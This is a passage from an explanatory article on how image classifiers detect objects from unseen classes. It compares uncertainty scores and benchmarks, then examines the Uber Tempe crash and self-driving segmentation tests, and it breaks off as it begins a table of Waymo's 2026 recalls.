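Li and colleagues go further than saying detection is hard. They call the whole approach of detecting unseen classes with a classifier trained on known ones misspecified. Their objection to scores based on disagreement applies to logit scores too, and distance scores measure only whether an image's features are unusual. None of these estimates the probability that the image comes from a different distribution. In one of their examples, logit scores from networks trained on ImageNet did no better than chance at separating pictures of striped textures from known classes. (ImageNet has a zebra class, which may be part of the reason.)

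A classifier trained only to tell known classes apart can often still help detect unseen ones, and more accurate classifiers tend to do this better. Vaze and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on known classes with their AUROC for separating known from unseen classes. Across the small datasets then standard in the field, the correlation was 0.95. Among different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unseen classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar. On one benchmark with 20 known classes, training for longer, using more varied training images and scoring each image by its largest logit raised AUROC from 0.58 to 0.83.

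Vaze and colleagues attribute the correlation to calibration, arguing that a more accurate classifier should also have more trustworthy confidence. But calibration concerns known classes, so it doesn't fully explain the correlation. The familiarity hypothesis explains it better, because finer distinctions between known classes require more specific features, which an unseen object is less likely to activate.

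These results are evidence against the claim that classifiers can't be expected to detect unseen classes at all, but they fit Li and colleagues' narrower point that detection isn't guaranteed when an unseen class shares the features of a known one. Vaze and colleagues found that a good bird-species classifier detected unseen species with an AUROC of 0.88 when they looked unlike the known ones and 0.79 when they looked more similar. On ImageNet the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. Increasing the number of unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points, so similarity mattered much more than variety. This is a particular problem for medicine and crop mapping, where a rare disease may look much like a common one and two crops can look nearly identical from above.

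## How is unfamiliarity scored, and how often are unseen classes caught?

Most uncertainty scores for detecting unseen classes use the probabilities, logits or features that a trained classifier already computes. Others compare several networks or need extra training images.

Scores catch far fewer images of unseen classes when those images closely resemble the known classes. In tests by Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, one of the better scores caught 84% of photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, but only 17% of images from a collection of classes similar to the known ones. They used the same threshold for both, set to give about 5% false alarms.

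### Scores from probabilities and logits

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability with its sign reversed, so that low confidence gives a high score:

u(x) = −max_j p_j

Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

u(x) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_c log p_c)

Suppose two images each have a largest probability of 50%. For the first image, one other class gets the remaining 50%, and for the second, two other classes get 25% each. The images are equally uncertain when scored by largest probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

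Neither score takes much extra computing, because the network already produces the probabilities. Both fail when softmax gives an unseen object a high probability of belonging to a known class, as with the horse classified as a pedestrian with 94% probability. They also cause false alarms on ambiguous images of known classes.

Two other scores use the logits directly:

largest logit: u(x) = −max_j z_j

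energy: u(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_c))

Energy is close to the largest-logit score when one class dominates, but it depends on the logits of every class. The horse, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, has an energy of −4.07, and the cyclist, with logits of 8, 7 and 0, has an energy of −8.31. The horse therefore scores as less familiar than the cyclist on energy, as it does on the largest logit. The largest probability gives the opposite ranking because it depends only on the gaps between logits.

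Logit scores take just as little compute, but they miss unseen objects that produce large logits. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz warn that the largest logit often indicates more certainty as inputs move further from the training data, a behaviour that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

Some newer methods alter the features before computing the logits. ReAct caps unusually large feature values so that a few strong activations alone can't produce a large logit. ASH sets most of the features to zero and adjusts the rest. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods in their OpenOOD benchmark. ReAct added little to the network's usual running time, while ASH was among the methods that could take many times longer.

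### Distances between features

Distance scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes. For the Mahalanobis distance, developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how the features vary together. The score for an image with features h is its distance to the nearest class:

u(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

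This formula measures distance relative to normal variation. A gap of 5 is large for a feature that usually varies by about 1, but small for one that usually varies by about 10.

The matrices make the score slow to compute. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features, so comparing an image with 1,000 classes takes about four billion multiplications. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) timed a recent version of the Mahalanobis score at 65 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for a score that uses only the network's outputs. Both times include running the network.

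The Mahalanobis score also tends to fail when there are many classes, because variation unrelated to class can hide the differences between classes. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 1,000 known classes, its AUROC was only 0.55 for unseen classes similar to the known ones. Subtracting the image's distance to the training set as a whole cancels much of the variation that all classes share, and this raised the AUROC to 0.77.

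Nearest-neighbour scores use the average distance from h to the k closest features in a stored set of known-class images. They make no assumption about the shape of each class, but the system has to store the features and search them for every new image. At four bytes per number, ResNet-50 features for the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet would take about 10 gigabytes. These scores typically fail on an unseen class that closely resembles a known one, because its images also have close neighbours.

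Every score computed from features depends on what the features record. Many networks measure how strongly a pattern matches at each position in the image, then average these responses to get one feature. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue in *DAVIS* that averaging discards useful information. Suppose the responses at four positions are 8, 0, 0 and 0 for one image and 2, 2, 2 and 2 for another. Both average 2, but only the first image contains a strong match for the pattern.

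Hassan and colleagues added a multiple of the standard deviation to each average. They tested this on five collections of relatively easy unseen classes, using nearest-neighbour distances and the Swin-B network. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images, the share of unseen-class images accepted fell from 69% to 37%.

### Disagreement between networks

Developers can also measure disagreement among the separately trained networks in an ensemble. They can use the mutual information formula that Michelmore and colleagues applied to dropout, with one term per network instead of one per pass.

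Five networks take five times as much computing to train and run as one. Dropout needs only one trained network, but that network has to process each image many times. MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output) uses less computing by training a single network to label several different images at once. After training, the network receives several copies of the same image and averages its answers, so it acts somewhat like an ensemble.

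Disagreement fails when all the networks make the same mistake, which is likely if they have learned similar features from the same images. In Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.86 with dropout networks, while disagreement between dropout passes did barely better than guessing. An ensemble may therefore be more useful for improving the probabilities than for measuring disagreement.

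### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure uses a second set of training images, which show things outside the known classes. The network learns to label the known-class images as usual and to spread its probability evenly when it receives an outlier:

loss = (labelling loss on known-class images) + α × KL(even split, prediction on outliers)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. α sets how much the outliers count. This method adds no new label, unlike an "anything else" class, and developers can use the largest probability as the score afterwards.

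Outlier exposure requires retraining and a suitable collection of outliers, and it helps mainly when the outliers resemble the unseen classes. Zhang and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and no categories shared between the outlier set and the test. For unseen classes similar to the known ones, AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the largest logit without outliers. One of the test collections resembled the outlier set, which probably explains much of the gain. For dissimilar classes, outlier exposure scored 0.81, slightly below the 0.82 of nearest-neighbour distance.

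*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an even split across the known classes is the wrong target for outliers. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck, and the outlier is a school bus, an even split teaches the network to ignore that a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat. *AOE* instead uses the network's own prediction as the target, softened by a temperature that the network learns during training.

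This lowered FPR95 compared with ordinary outlier exposure. FPR95 here is the share of unseen-class images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images. With 200 ImageNet classes, FPR95 fell by about 2% for both similar and dissimilar unseen classes. With CIFAR-100, it fell by 0.6% for similar classes and 9.1% for dissimilar ones.

Developers who have no outliers can try generating artificial ones. Lu and colleagues describe methods that do this, for instance by picking points in sparsely populated parts of the feature space. One of these methods, VOS, made almost no difference in Zhang and colleagues' test with 200 ImageNet classes. Its AUROC was 0.83 for similar classes and 0.91 for dissimilar ones, the same to two decimal places as the energy score with an ordinary network.

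### Learning a "none of these" output

As an alternative to reject-or-classify, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz propose unified uncertainty calibration, which turns the uncertainty score u(x) into an extra logit alongside the class logits. They relabel the most uncertain 5% of held-back images as "none of these", then fit a function τ that maps u(x) to the extra logit so that softmax over all the logits predicts the new labels as well as possible.

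The probability of "none of these" is then

p_none = exp(τ(u(x))) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_c) + exp(τ(u(x))))

Suppose the horse's uncertainty score gives an extra logit of 6. With its other logits at 4, 1 and 0, the probability of "none of these" is 87%, so the system abstains. A pedestrian in an odd costume might have the same uncertainty score but logits of 9, 1 and 0. The system would be 95% confident in "pedestrian". Reject-or-classify would have to reject both images or classify both, because their uncertainty scores are equal.

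The system can also abstain on an image with a moderate uncertainty score if all its logits are weak. But it will miss more unseen objects than reject-or-classify if those objects often have both high uncertainty scores and large logits. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz show that the change in the miss rate depends on which of these two kinds of unseen image is more common.

They compared the two rules using four uncertainty scores and a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain unseen classes that look similar to the known ones, while those in iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O should be easier to detect. The table gives the percentage of unseen-class images that each system missed, first with reject-or-classify and then with unified calibration.

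| Unseen classes | Largest logit | ASH | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 84.8 → 83.1 | 83.2 → 82.1 | 47.2 → 47.2 | 87.1 → 85.1 |
| NINCO | 77.2 → 75.0 | 67.6 → 66.2 | 30.8 → 30.4 | 73.3 → 68.2 |
| iNaturalist | 51.8 → 48.3 | 15.9 → 15.7 | 16.5 → 14.3 | 58.5 → 51.1 |
| Textures | 52.9 → 50.0 | 16.3 → 16.6 | 28.0 → 24.9 | 10.5 → 9.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 58.6 → 55.3 | 34.6 → 33.3 | 21.5 → 19.6 | 55.3 → 49.4 |

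Unified calibration reduced misses in almost every case, by up to 7.4 percentage points. It also made the stated confidence more accurate on all five collections, lowering expected calibration error by 0.7 to 5.3 points. The error rate on known classes, counting both wrong labels and false alarms, rose by at most 1 point. That increase was for nearest neighbours on images with added noise, blur and similar damage. With the largest logit, the error rate on ordinary test images rose from 25.2% to 25.4%.

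The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of rule. Unified calibration uses only the logits and the uncertainty score, so it can't detect an unseen object that looks familiar on both. Also, its examples of "none of these" are unusual images of known classes, which may look nothing like the unseen classes.

The Mahalanobis column makes that score look better at catching unseen classes than it should. With Mahalanobis, the error rate on known classes rose from 24.9% on the images used to set the threshold to 34.1% on new ones, while the other scores' error rates rose by less than 1 point. The system presumably abstained on far more than 5% of the new known-class images, and a system that abstains more often also catches more unseen classes.

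### The 2021 benchmark

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz built their benchmark, UIMNET, because earlier tests mostly used small images and easy contrasts, such as handwritten digits against pictures of clothing. They took both the known and the unseen classes from ImageNet, so that a score couldn't separate them merely by differences in image source.

To choose the classes, they used a trained network to calculate average features for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar classes until two groups were left. They used all 266 classes in one group as the known classes and 266 from the other as the unseen ones. Because the algorithm merges similar classes first, the unseen classes are visually very different from the known ones, which makes this an easier test than SSB-Hard or NINCO.

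They compared eight ways of training a classifier:

- ordinary training
- mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels
- soft labels, which replace targets of 0% and 100% with less extreme ones
- dropout
- MIMO
- radial basis function networks, designed to give even probabilities far from the training data
- random network distillation and orthonormal certificates, which each train a small extra network whose errors should be larger on unfamiliar images

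They trained each kind 60 times, covering two network sizes, five groups of settings, three random splits of the data, and versions with and without a constraint called spectral normalisation. They also tested ensembles of five.

The six general-purpose scores were the largest probability, the gap between the two largest probabilities, entropy, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the pixels, a density estimate based on the features, and the largest probability averaged over altered copies of the image. Some training methods also had their own scores. As is usual, a threshold on the score determined whether an image was rejected or classified.

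Entropy was the best score by a wide margin. These are its results with ResNet-50, without temperature scaling or spectral normalisation. The ± figures are standard deviations over the three data splits.

| Training method | AUROC | Known-class images accepted | Unseen-class images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.869 | 94.1% | 38.2% ± 1.2 |
| Ordinary, ensemble of five | 0.874 | 94.1% | 37.5% ± 0.8 |
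| MIMO | 0.871 | 94.2% | 40.3% ± 1.3 |
| Mixup | 0.860 | 93.9% | 36.4% ± 1.8 |
| Dropout | 0.859 | 94.2% | 35.7% ± 0.5 |
| Soft labels | 0.843 | 94.1% | 31.8% ± 2.6 |

With ordinary training, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 but missed 62% of unseen-class images at a threshold that only about 5% of known-class images exceed. An unseen-class image can easily score as more uncertain than most known-class images and still fall below that threshold.

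The other scores did worse. Averaging over altered copies of the image, for example, flagged only 11% of unseen-class images with an ordinary network. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz couldn't get competitive results from radial basis function networks or the density score. They suspect that 266 classes are too many for density estimates that work with ten classes.

Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its results. It says that ensembles improved every measure of detection for every method except MIMO. With ordinary training, however, the ensemble had a slightly higher AUROC than a single network but flagged slightly fewer unseen-class images, a difference within the noise. The paper recommends either a single MIMO network or an ensemble with temperature scaling, but that ensemble flagged 36.6% of unseen-class images, no better than a single ordinary network without temperature scaling.

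MIMO's lead is also doubtful. Random network distillation and orthonormal certificates differ from ordinary training only in an extra network, which the entropy score doesn't use, so under that score they are effectively repeats of ordinary training. They flagged 36.5% and 35.8% of unseen-class images, compared with 38.2% for ordinary training. This 2.4-point spread between effectively equivalent methods is larger than MIMO's 2.1-point lead over ordinary training.

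Ensembles helped more clearly on known classes, where accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.2% and expected calibration error fell from 5% to 3%. They did not make the classifier noticeably better at abstaining.

### Progress since 2021

Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 is broader, covering about 40 methods and several sets of known classes. Its ImageNet test uses the same five collections of unseen classes as Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's. The "near" group consists of SSB-Hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories outside the standard 1,000, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that researchers selected by hand. The other three collections make up the "far" group.

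With 1,000 varied known classes, it is hard to tell from names alone which unseen classes are similar to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet collections into near and far groups by how difficult they were for the detection methods. This choice guarantees some gap between near and far results, although the near collections also look more like the known classes.

The table shows AUROC for several scores, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

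| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Largest logit | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

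On ImageNet, using logits instead of probabilities helps with the far classes but makes no difference to the near ones. That fits Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, since an object that looks like a known class should activate many of the same features and so produce large logits. Combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on several distorted versions of each image, gave the benchmark's best result on the near classes, 0.82, and reached 0.96 on the far ones.

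Pasarkar and Dieng report newer results in their May 2026 paper, where they also propose a score of their own. It asks how much more varied a class would become if the new image joined it. Their measure of variety, the Vendi score, is 1 when all the images in a class have identical features and rises as the features point in more directions. For each class c, the novelty of an image is

Δ_c(x) = log(variety of class c with x added) − log(variety of class c without x)

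The method adds up these values, giving more weight to classes to which the network assigns higher probability. For some networks, it also subtracts a similar measure for the whole training set. An approximation reduces the time to 0.8 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, including running the network. The score works about as well with 1% of the training images as with all of them.

Averaged over three types of network, its AUROC was 0.75 on SSB-Hard, 0.86 on NINCO, and between 0.92 and 0.97 on the three far collections. That was the best average among the 12 methods compared. The largest probability, which researchers proposed as a score in 2016, had an AUROC of 0.71 on SSB-Hard, 0.80 on NINCO, and between 0.84 and 0.89 on the far collections. After a decade of work, unseen classes that look different are fairly easy to detect, but detection of the hardest similar ones has improved only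 modestly.

Unseen classes are harder to detect when images of the known classes differ from the training images. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test after adding damaged photographs, artistic pictures and newly collected photographs of known classes, all of which a classifier should still recognise. The AUROC of the largest probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61 for near classes and from 0.85 to 0.72 for far ones. Most other methods also lost more than 0.10 on the near classes, where the best combination of methods reached only 0.70. Many methods give a drawing of a dog a score similar to that of an unseen class, so a threshold chosen on clean photographs would give far more false alarms on drawings.

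### Why rankings change

No method was best in all of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Of the scores in the table, ASH was the best for ImageNet and the worst for CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best for CIFAR-10 but second to last for near classes on ImageNet.

The number of known classes is probably part of the reason. With ten classes, there may be a lot of empty space between the groups of features, and an unseen object's features often fall there. With a thousand classes, they are more likely to fall close to a known class by chance, which makes distance scores in particular less reliable.

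Detection also depends on the kind of unseen image. In Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison, nearest-neighbour distance had the highest AUROC of any method on Textures, at 0.94, but only 0.57 on SSB-Hard. A close-up of a woven or cracked surface has no close neighbours because its features are unlike those of most objects, whereas an animal that resembles a known species has many close neighbours.

Changing the network can have an even larger effect. Hassan and colleagues tested the same scores on two modern networks, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, using five far collections. Energy had an average AUROC of 0.62 on Swin-B and 0.87 on ConvNeXt-B. ASH rose from 0.17 to 0.86, while GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, fell from 0.82 to 0.40.

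An AUROC of 0.17 is much worse than guessing, because it means the unseen-class image looked more familiar than the known-class one in about 83% of pairs. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.83, but a developer would need examples of unseen classes to know to reverse it. Pasarkar and Dieng suggest why related methods that rescale features can fail. These methods rely on known-class images producing higher average activations than unseen-class ones, which doesn't always happen with transformers such as Swin-B.

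Rankings also depend on how researchers choose each method's settings. Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier papers chose settings using the test images, which makes a method look better than it would be in use. Their benchmark uses a separate set of unseen classes to choose settings. Pasarkar and Dieng used images of random noise instead, but acknowledge that noise may not represent what a system encounters in practice.

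A setting that improves results on separate validation data can still worsen them elsewhere. Wang and Xiao tested a rule that moves an image's features towards those of the known classes before scoring it. One version of the rule raised AUROC on held-back validation data but, with the same settings, consistently lowered it on the target benchmarks.

They explain such reversals by looking at pairs of one known-class and one unseen-class image. Leaving ties aside, the change in AUROC is

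change in AUROC = (share of pairs corrected) − (share of pairs spoiled)

Suppose a known-class image has a familiarity score of 5 and an unseen-class image has 4.5, which is the correct order. If the adjustment raises the scores to 6 and 6.5, both images look more familiar, but the unseen-class image now scores higher. The effect of a small adjustment therefore depends on pairs whose scores were already nearly equal, and these pairs change with the set of unseen classes.

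Developers therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a score. They have to test the candidate scores on the network they will use, with examples of the unseen classes that are likely to appear, including some that look like the known classes.

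## What happens when a self-driving car meets something outside its training?

Besides labelling the objects around it, a self-driving car has to predict where they are going and avoid them. Michelmore and colleagues' simulated cars used one network to turn camera images directly into steering angles, but many driving systems split the job into steps. In those systems, a wrong label causes harm through the later steps that rely on it.

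### From detection to steering

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one such system in detail after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system repeated these steps as it drove:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar detected objects. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so a pulse that returns after 0.2 microseconds has hit something 30 metres away.
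2. The software tracked each object from moment to moment and calculated its speed and direction.
3. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant an unknown object.
4. It predicted where the object would go. The label determined the object's likely goal, so a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally carry on along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to produce several possible paths.
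5. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or direction.

A car can detect an object in the right place and still mispredict where it will go because the label is wrong. Suppose a person crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second has reached the lane next to the car's. In three seconds they will walk 4.5 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, and may be directly in front of the car. If the software has labelled them a vehicle, it predicts that they will travel along their current lane. That path doesn't cross the car's, so the car doesn't slow down.

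A self-driving car can also label an object correctly but predict its movement wrongly. A pickup truck on the back of a tow truck is a vehicle, but it moves with the tow truck rather than in the direction its wheels point. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued an earlier recall over software that could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to Geo News's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

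Two design choices made Uber's system especially dependent on labels. First, when an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions and based its new prediction on the new label alone. Second, the software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and counted them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict their path from their speed, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

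### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lights. Uber's car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, and she was crossing from its left. The table shows how the system labelled her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
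| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane |

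The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. For about four seconds after the first detection, the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path, although she was walking towards it. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the record of her movement. By the time it had enough new positions to predict any movement, it had labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it.

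With 1.5 seconds left, the software treated the woman as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her, but she was walking to the right. Within 0.3 seconds that plan was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because it required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking very abruptly.

In an emergency, the system delayed its planned braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay also gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

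The one-second period ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so the design called only for an audible warning and a gradual slowdown, and the car didn't brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, killing her.

The operator was the system's main fallback, and she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB's full report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the impact.

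The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could have been another fallback, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies.

### Would abstaining have helped?

Pedestrians and bicycles were both on Uber's list of classes. The NTSB attributes the failure to label the woman correctly to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design didn't allow for. So the crash is closer to a case of a known class in an unexpected place than an unseen class, though a person pushing a bicycle also looks different from a person walking alone.

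The system in effect abstained several times by classifying the object as "other", which meant unknown. It first did so 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. Stopping from 45 mph within that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 2 m/s², far below the system's limit of 7 m/s².

But when the software abstained from classifying an object, it made the bad assumption that the object would stay where it was. Even if the software had labelled her "other" the whole time, it would have predicted no conflict until she reached the car's lane, about 1.5 seconds before impact. Stopping in time would then have required braking at about 7 m/s². Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching that level would have taken 1.4 seconds.

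A better fallback would have used her measured movement, which doesn't require a label. Uber later made this change by having the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The company also removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, let the car brake hard to reduce the impact of an unavoidable crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

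Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software. This version correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started controlled braking with more than 4 seconds left. The result comes from Uber's own simulation, and the software included all the changes at once. Because the new version identified her correctly, the test doesn't show whether the car would have stopped for an object it couldn't identify.

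The changing labels could have served as an uncertainty score. If an object's label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second, the system shouldn't trust that label, just as it shouldn't trust a prediction on which the members of an ensemble disagree. The car could have slowed down until the label settled. This would work less well if the labels of harmless objects also changed often, and Uber's worry about false alarms suggests that its system made many such mistakes. After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

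### Finding unknown objects in camera images

Radar and lidar detected the woman in Tempe early, but a car may also need to find unknown objects with its cameras. Researchers test this by running a network on street images that contain objects outside its training classes and checking which pixels get high uncertainty scores.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares more than 20 methods on two such tests. The obstacle test from Chan and colleagues' *SegmentMeIfYouCan* has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, showing 31 different obstacles. LostAndFound-NoKnown has 1,043 images with obstacles from seven categories. Its lighting, cameras and locations match those of Cityscapes, which supplies the known classes.

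FPR95 here is the share of normal pixels that a method flags when it catches 95% of unknown-object pixels. A low value can still mean many false alarms, because unknown objects usually take up little of an image. If one pixel in 1,000 belongs to an unknown object, and a method flags all of those pixels and 1% of the normal ones, about ten of every eleven pixels it flags are normal.

For this reason, researchers also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown-object pixels that the method flags. AUPRC averages precision over different levels of recall, and a perfect score is 100%.

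Both measures count pixels, so one large object can outweigh many small ones. The F1 score counts whole objects instead:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false)

A method that finds 78 of 100 objects and reports 22 that don't exist has an F1 of 78%. A flagged area counts as a find only if it overlaps the object closely enough, and the published scores are averages over several overlap thresholds. A car might therefore brake correctly for an object that counts as missed.

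The table shows FPR95 and F1 for some of the methods, in percent.

| Method | Obstacle test, FPR95 | Obstacle test, F1 | LostAndFound, FPR95 | LostAndFound, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 16.6 | 6.3 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| Dropout | 50.3 | 1.1 | 35.6 | 13.0 |
| Ensemble | 77.2 | 1.3 | 82.0 | 2.7 |
| PixOOD | 0.3 | 50.8 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| UEM | 0.1 | 43.3 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| RbA | 0.08 | 57.4 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
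| LR | 0.2 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 72.6 |

The general-purpose scores in the first three rows are nearly useless for finding whole objects, and the specialised methods are far better. On the obstacle test, RbA's AUPRC was 95%, compared with 16% for the largest probability. At the measured FPR95, RbA would wrongly flag 800 pixels in an image with a million pixels of road, compared with 166,000 for the largest probability. But if RbA's 800 pixels were all next to each other, they could still look like a small obstacle.

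The largest probability did much worse in Chan and colleagues' other test, where its FPR95 was 72%. That test covered the whole street, which is probably harder to recognise as normal than a plain road surface.

No method in the table was best on every measure. LR had the highest F1 on both tests, but its FPR95 on LostAndFound was 100%, meaning that catching 95% of the unknown-object pixels required flagging every normal pixel too. F1 is arguably the more useful measure for a car, which can brake for a crate without flagging every corner of it. But the best F1 on either test was 78%, which leaves many objects missed or falsely detected.

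All the specialised methods in the table except PixOOD use a form of outlier exposure. Developers typically create the outliers by cutting objects out of general photo collections and pasting them into street scenes. Without this training, RbA's FPR95 on the obstacle test was 3.3% instead of 0.08%. Shoeb and colleagues also tried outlier exposure on their own network, using entropy as the score, and AUPRC rose from 43% to 82% on the obstacle test and from 37% to 85% on LostAndFound.

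They warn that a network may learn to detect the sample objects without getting better at detecting new ones. The tests contain too few kinds of obstacle to rule this out. For a related reason, Shoeb and colleagues left out another well-known benchmark, Fishyscapes. Part of it consists of street scenes with objects pasted in from other datasets, so a network trained on pasted objects could do well by detecting signs of pasting, which a real obstacle, such as a mattress on the road, doesn't have.

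All these tests use single images. A moving car receives many images per second and can compare them with data from its other sensors, so it could ignore a false obstacle that appears in only one frame. It also has to detect a real obstacle from far enough away to stop, which none of these scores measures directly.

### Avoiding an object without naming it

Many engineers would say that a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. Lidar can measure the distance to a sofa on the road even if the car's classifier has no "sofa" class. Occupancy methods extend this idea by dividing the space around the car into small cells and estimating whether each cell contains something solid. The planning software then looks for a route through the empty cells.

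This is a strong reply to the roadblock claim, because a system that doesn't need a label can't fail by choosing the wrong one. This approach works best for large, stationary objects. For moving objects, the system also has to estimate which cells will be occupied in a few seconds, which it can do from the objects' past movement. The Tempe crash shows the danger of skipping that step.

However, past movement is little help in predicting what an object will do if it hasn't moved yet. A child waiting at the kerb and a postbox are both stationary groups of occupied cells, but a careful driver slows down only for the child. Labels are therefore still useful for predicting behaviour, even if the car can avoid obstacles without them.

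Thin objects are another weakness. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of Waymo in 2024. The agency's *PE24016 Open Resume* lists collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles among the reasons. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles the following year, and FOX 26 Houston's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports that the company knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused injuries. Part of the explanation may be that a chain reflects few laser pulses and takes up little of a camera image. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's test cars had also hit a bent bollard that was sticking out into its lane.

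Harmless debris poses the opposite problem. An empty plastic bag occupies space, but a driver can safely run over it, and braking hard for it on a freeway could cause a rear-end collision. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars in the year and a half before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, but the NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed unnecessary braking.

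To ignore a plastic bag, the car has to recognise it, so it again needs a classifier with a list of classes. This classifier can fail more safely if its list contains only things that the car may drive over, because the car then avoids or brakes for everything else, including objects from unseen classes. The car would fail to react to a dangerous object only if the classifier mistook it for a harmless one, such as a rock for a paper bag.

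Some hazards aren't obstacles. A closed lane may be empty, floodwater can look like a flat surface, and a police officer's raised hand matters because it is a signal. Waymo's 2026 recalls involved all three.

### Waymo's 2026 recalls

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The company owns the cars, so in a recall it usually updates their software or restricts where they drive. NHTSA publishes the recall reports, but Waymo supplies the information in them.

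Waymo recalled its cars once over flooded roads, once over freeway construction zones, and twice in November, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. The table separates cases where the car failed to recognise a hazard from cases where it recognised the hazard but then did the wrong thing.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Type of failure |
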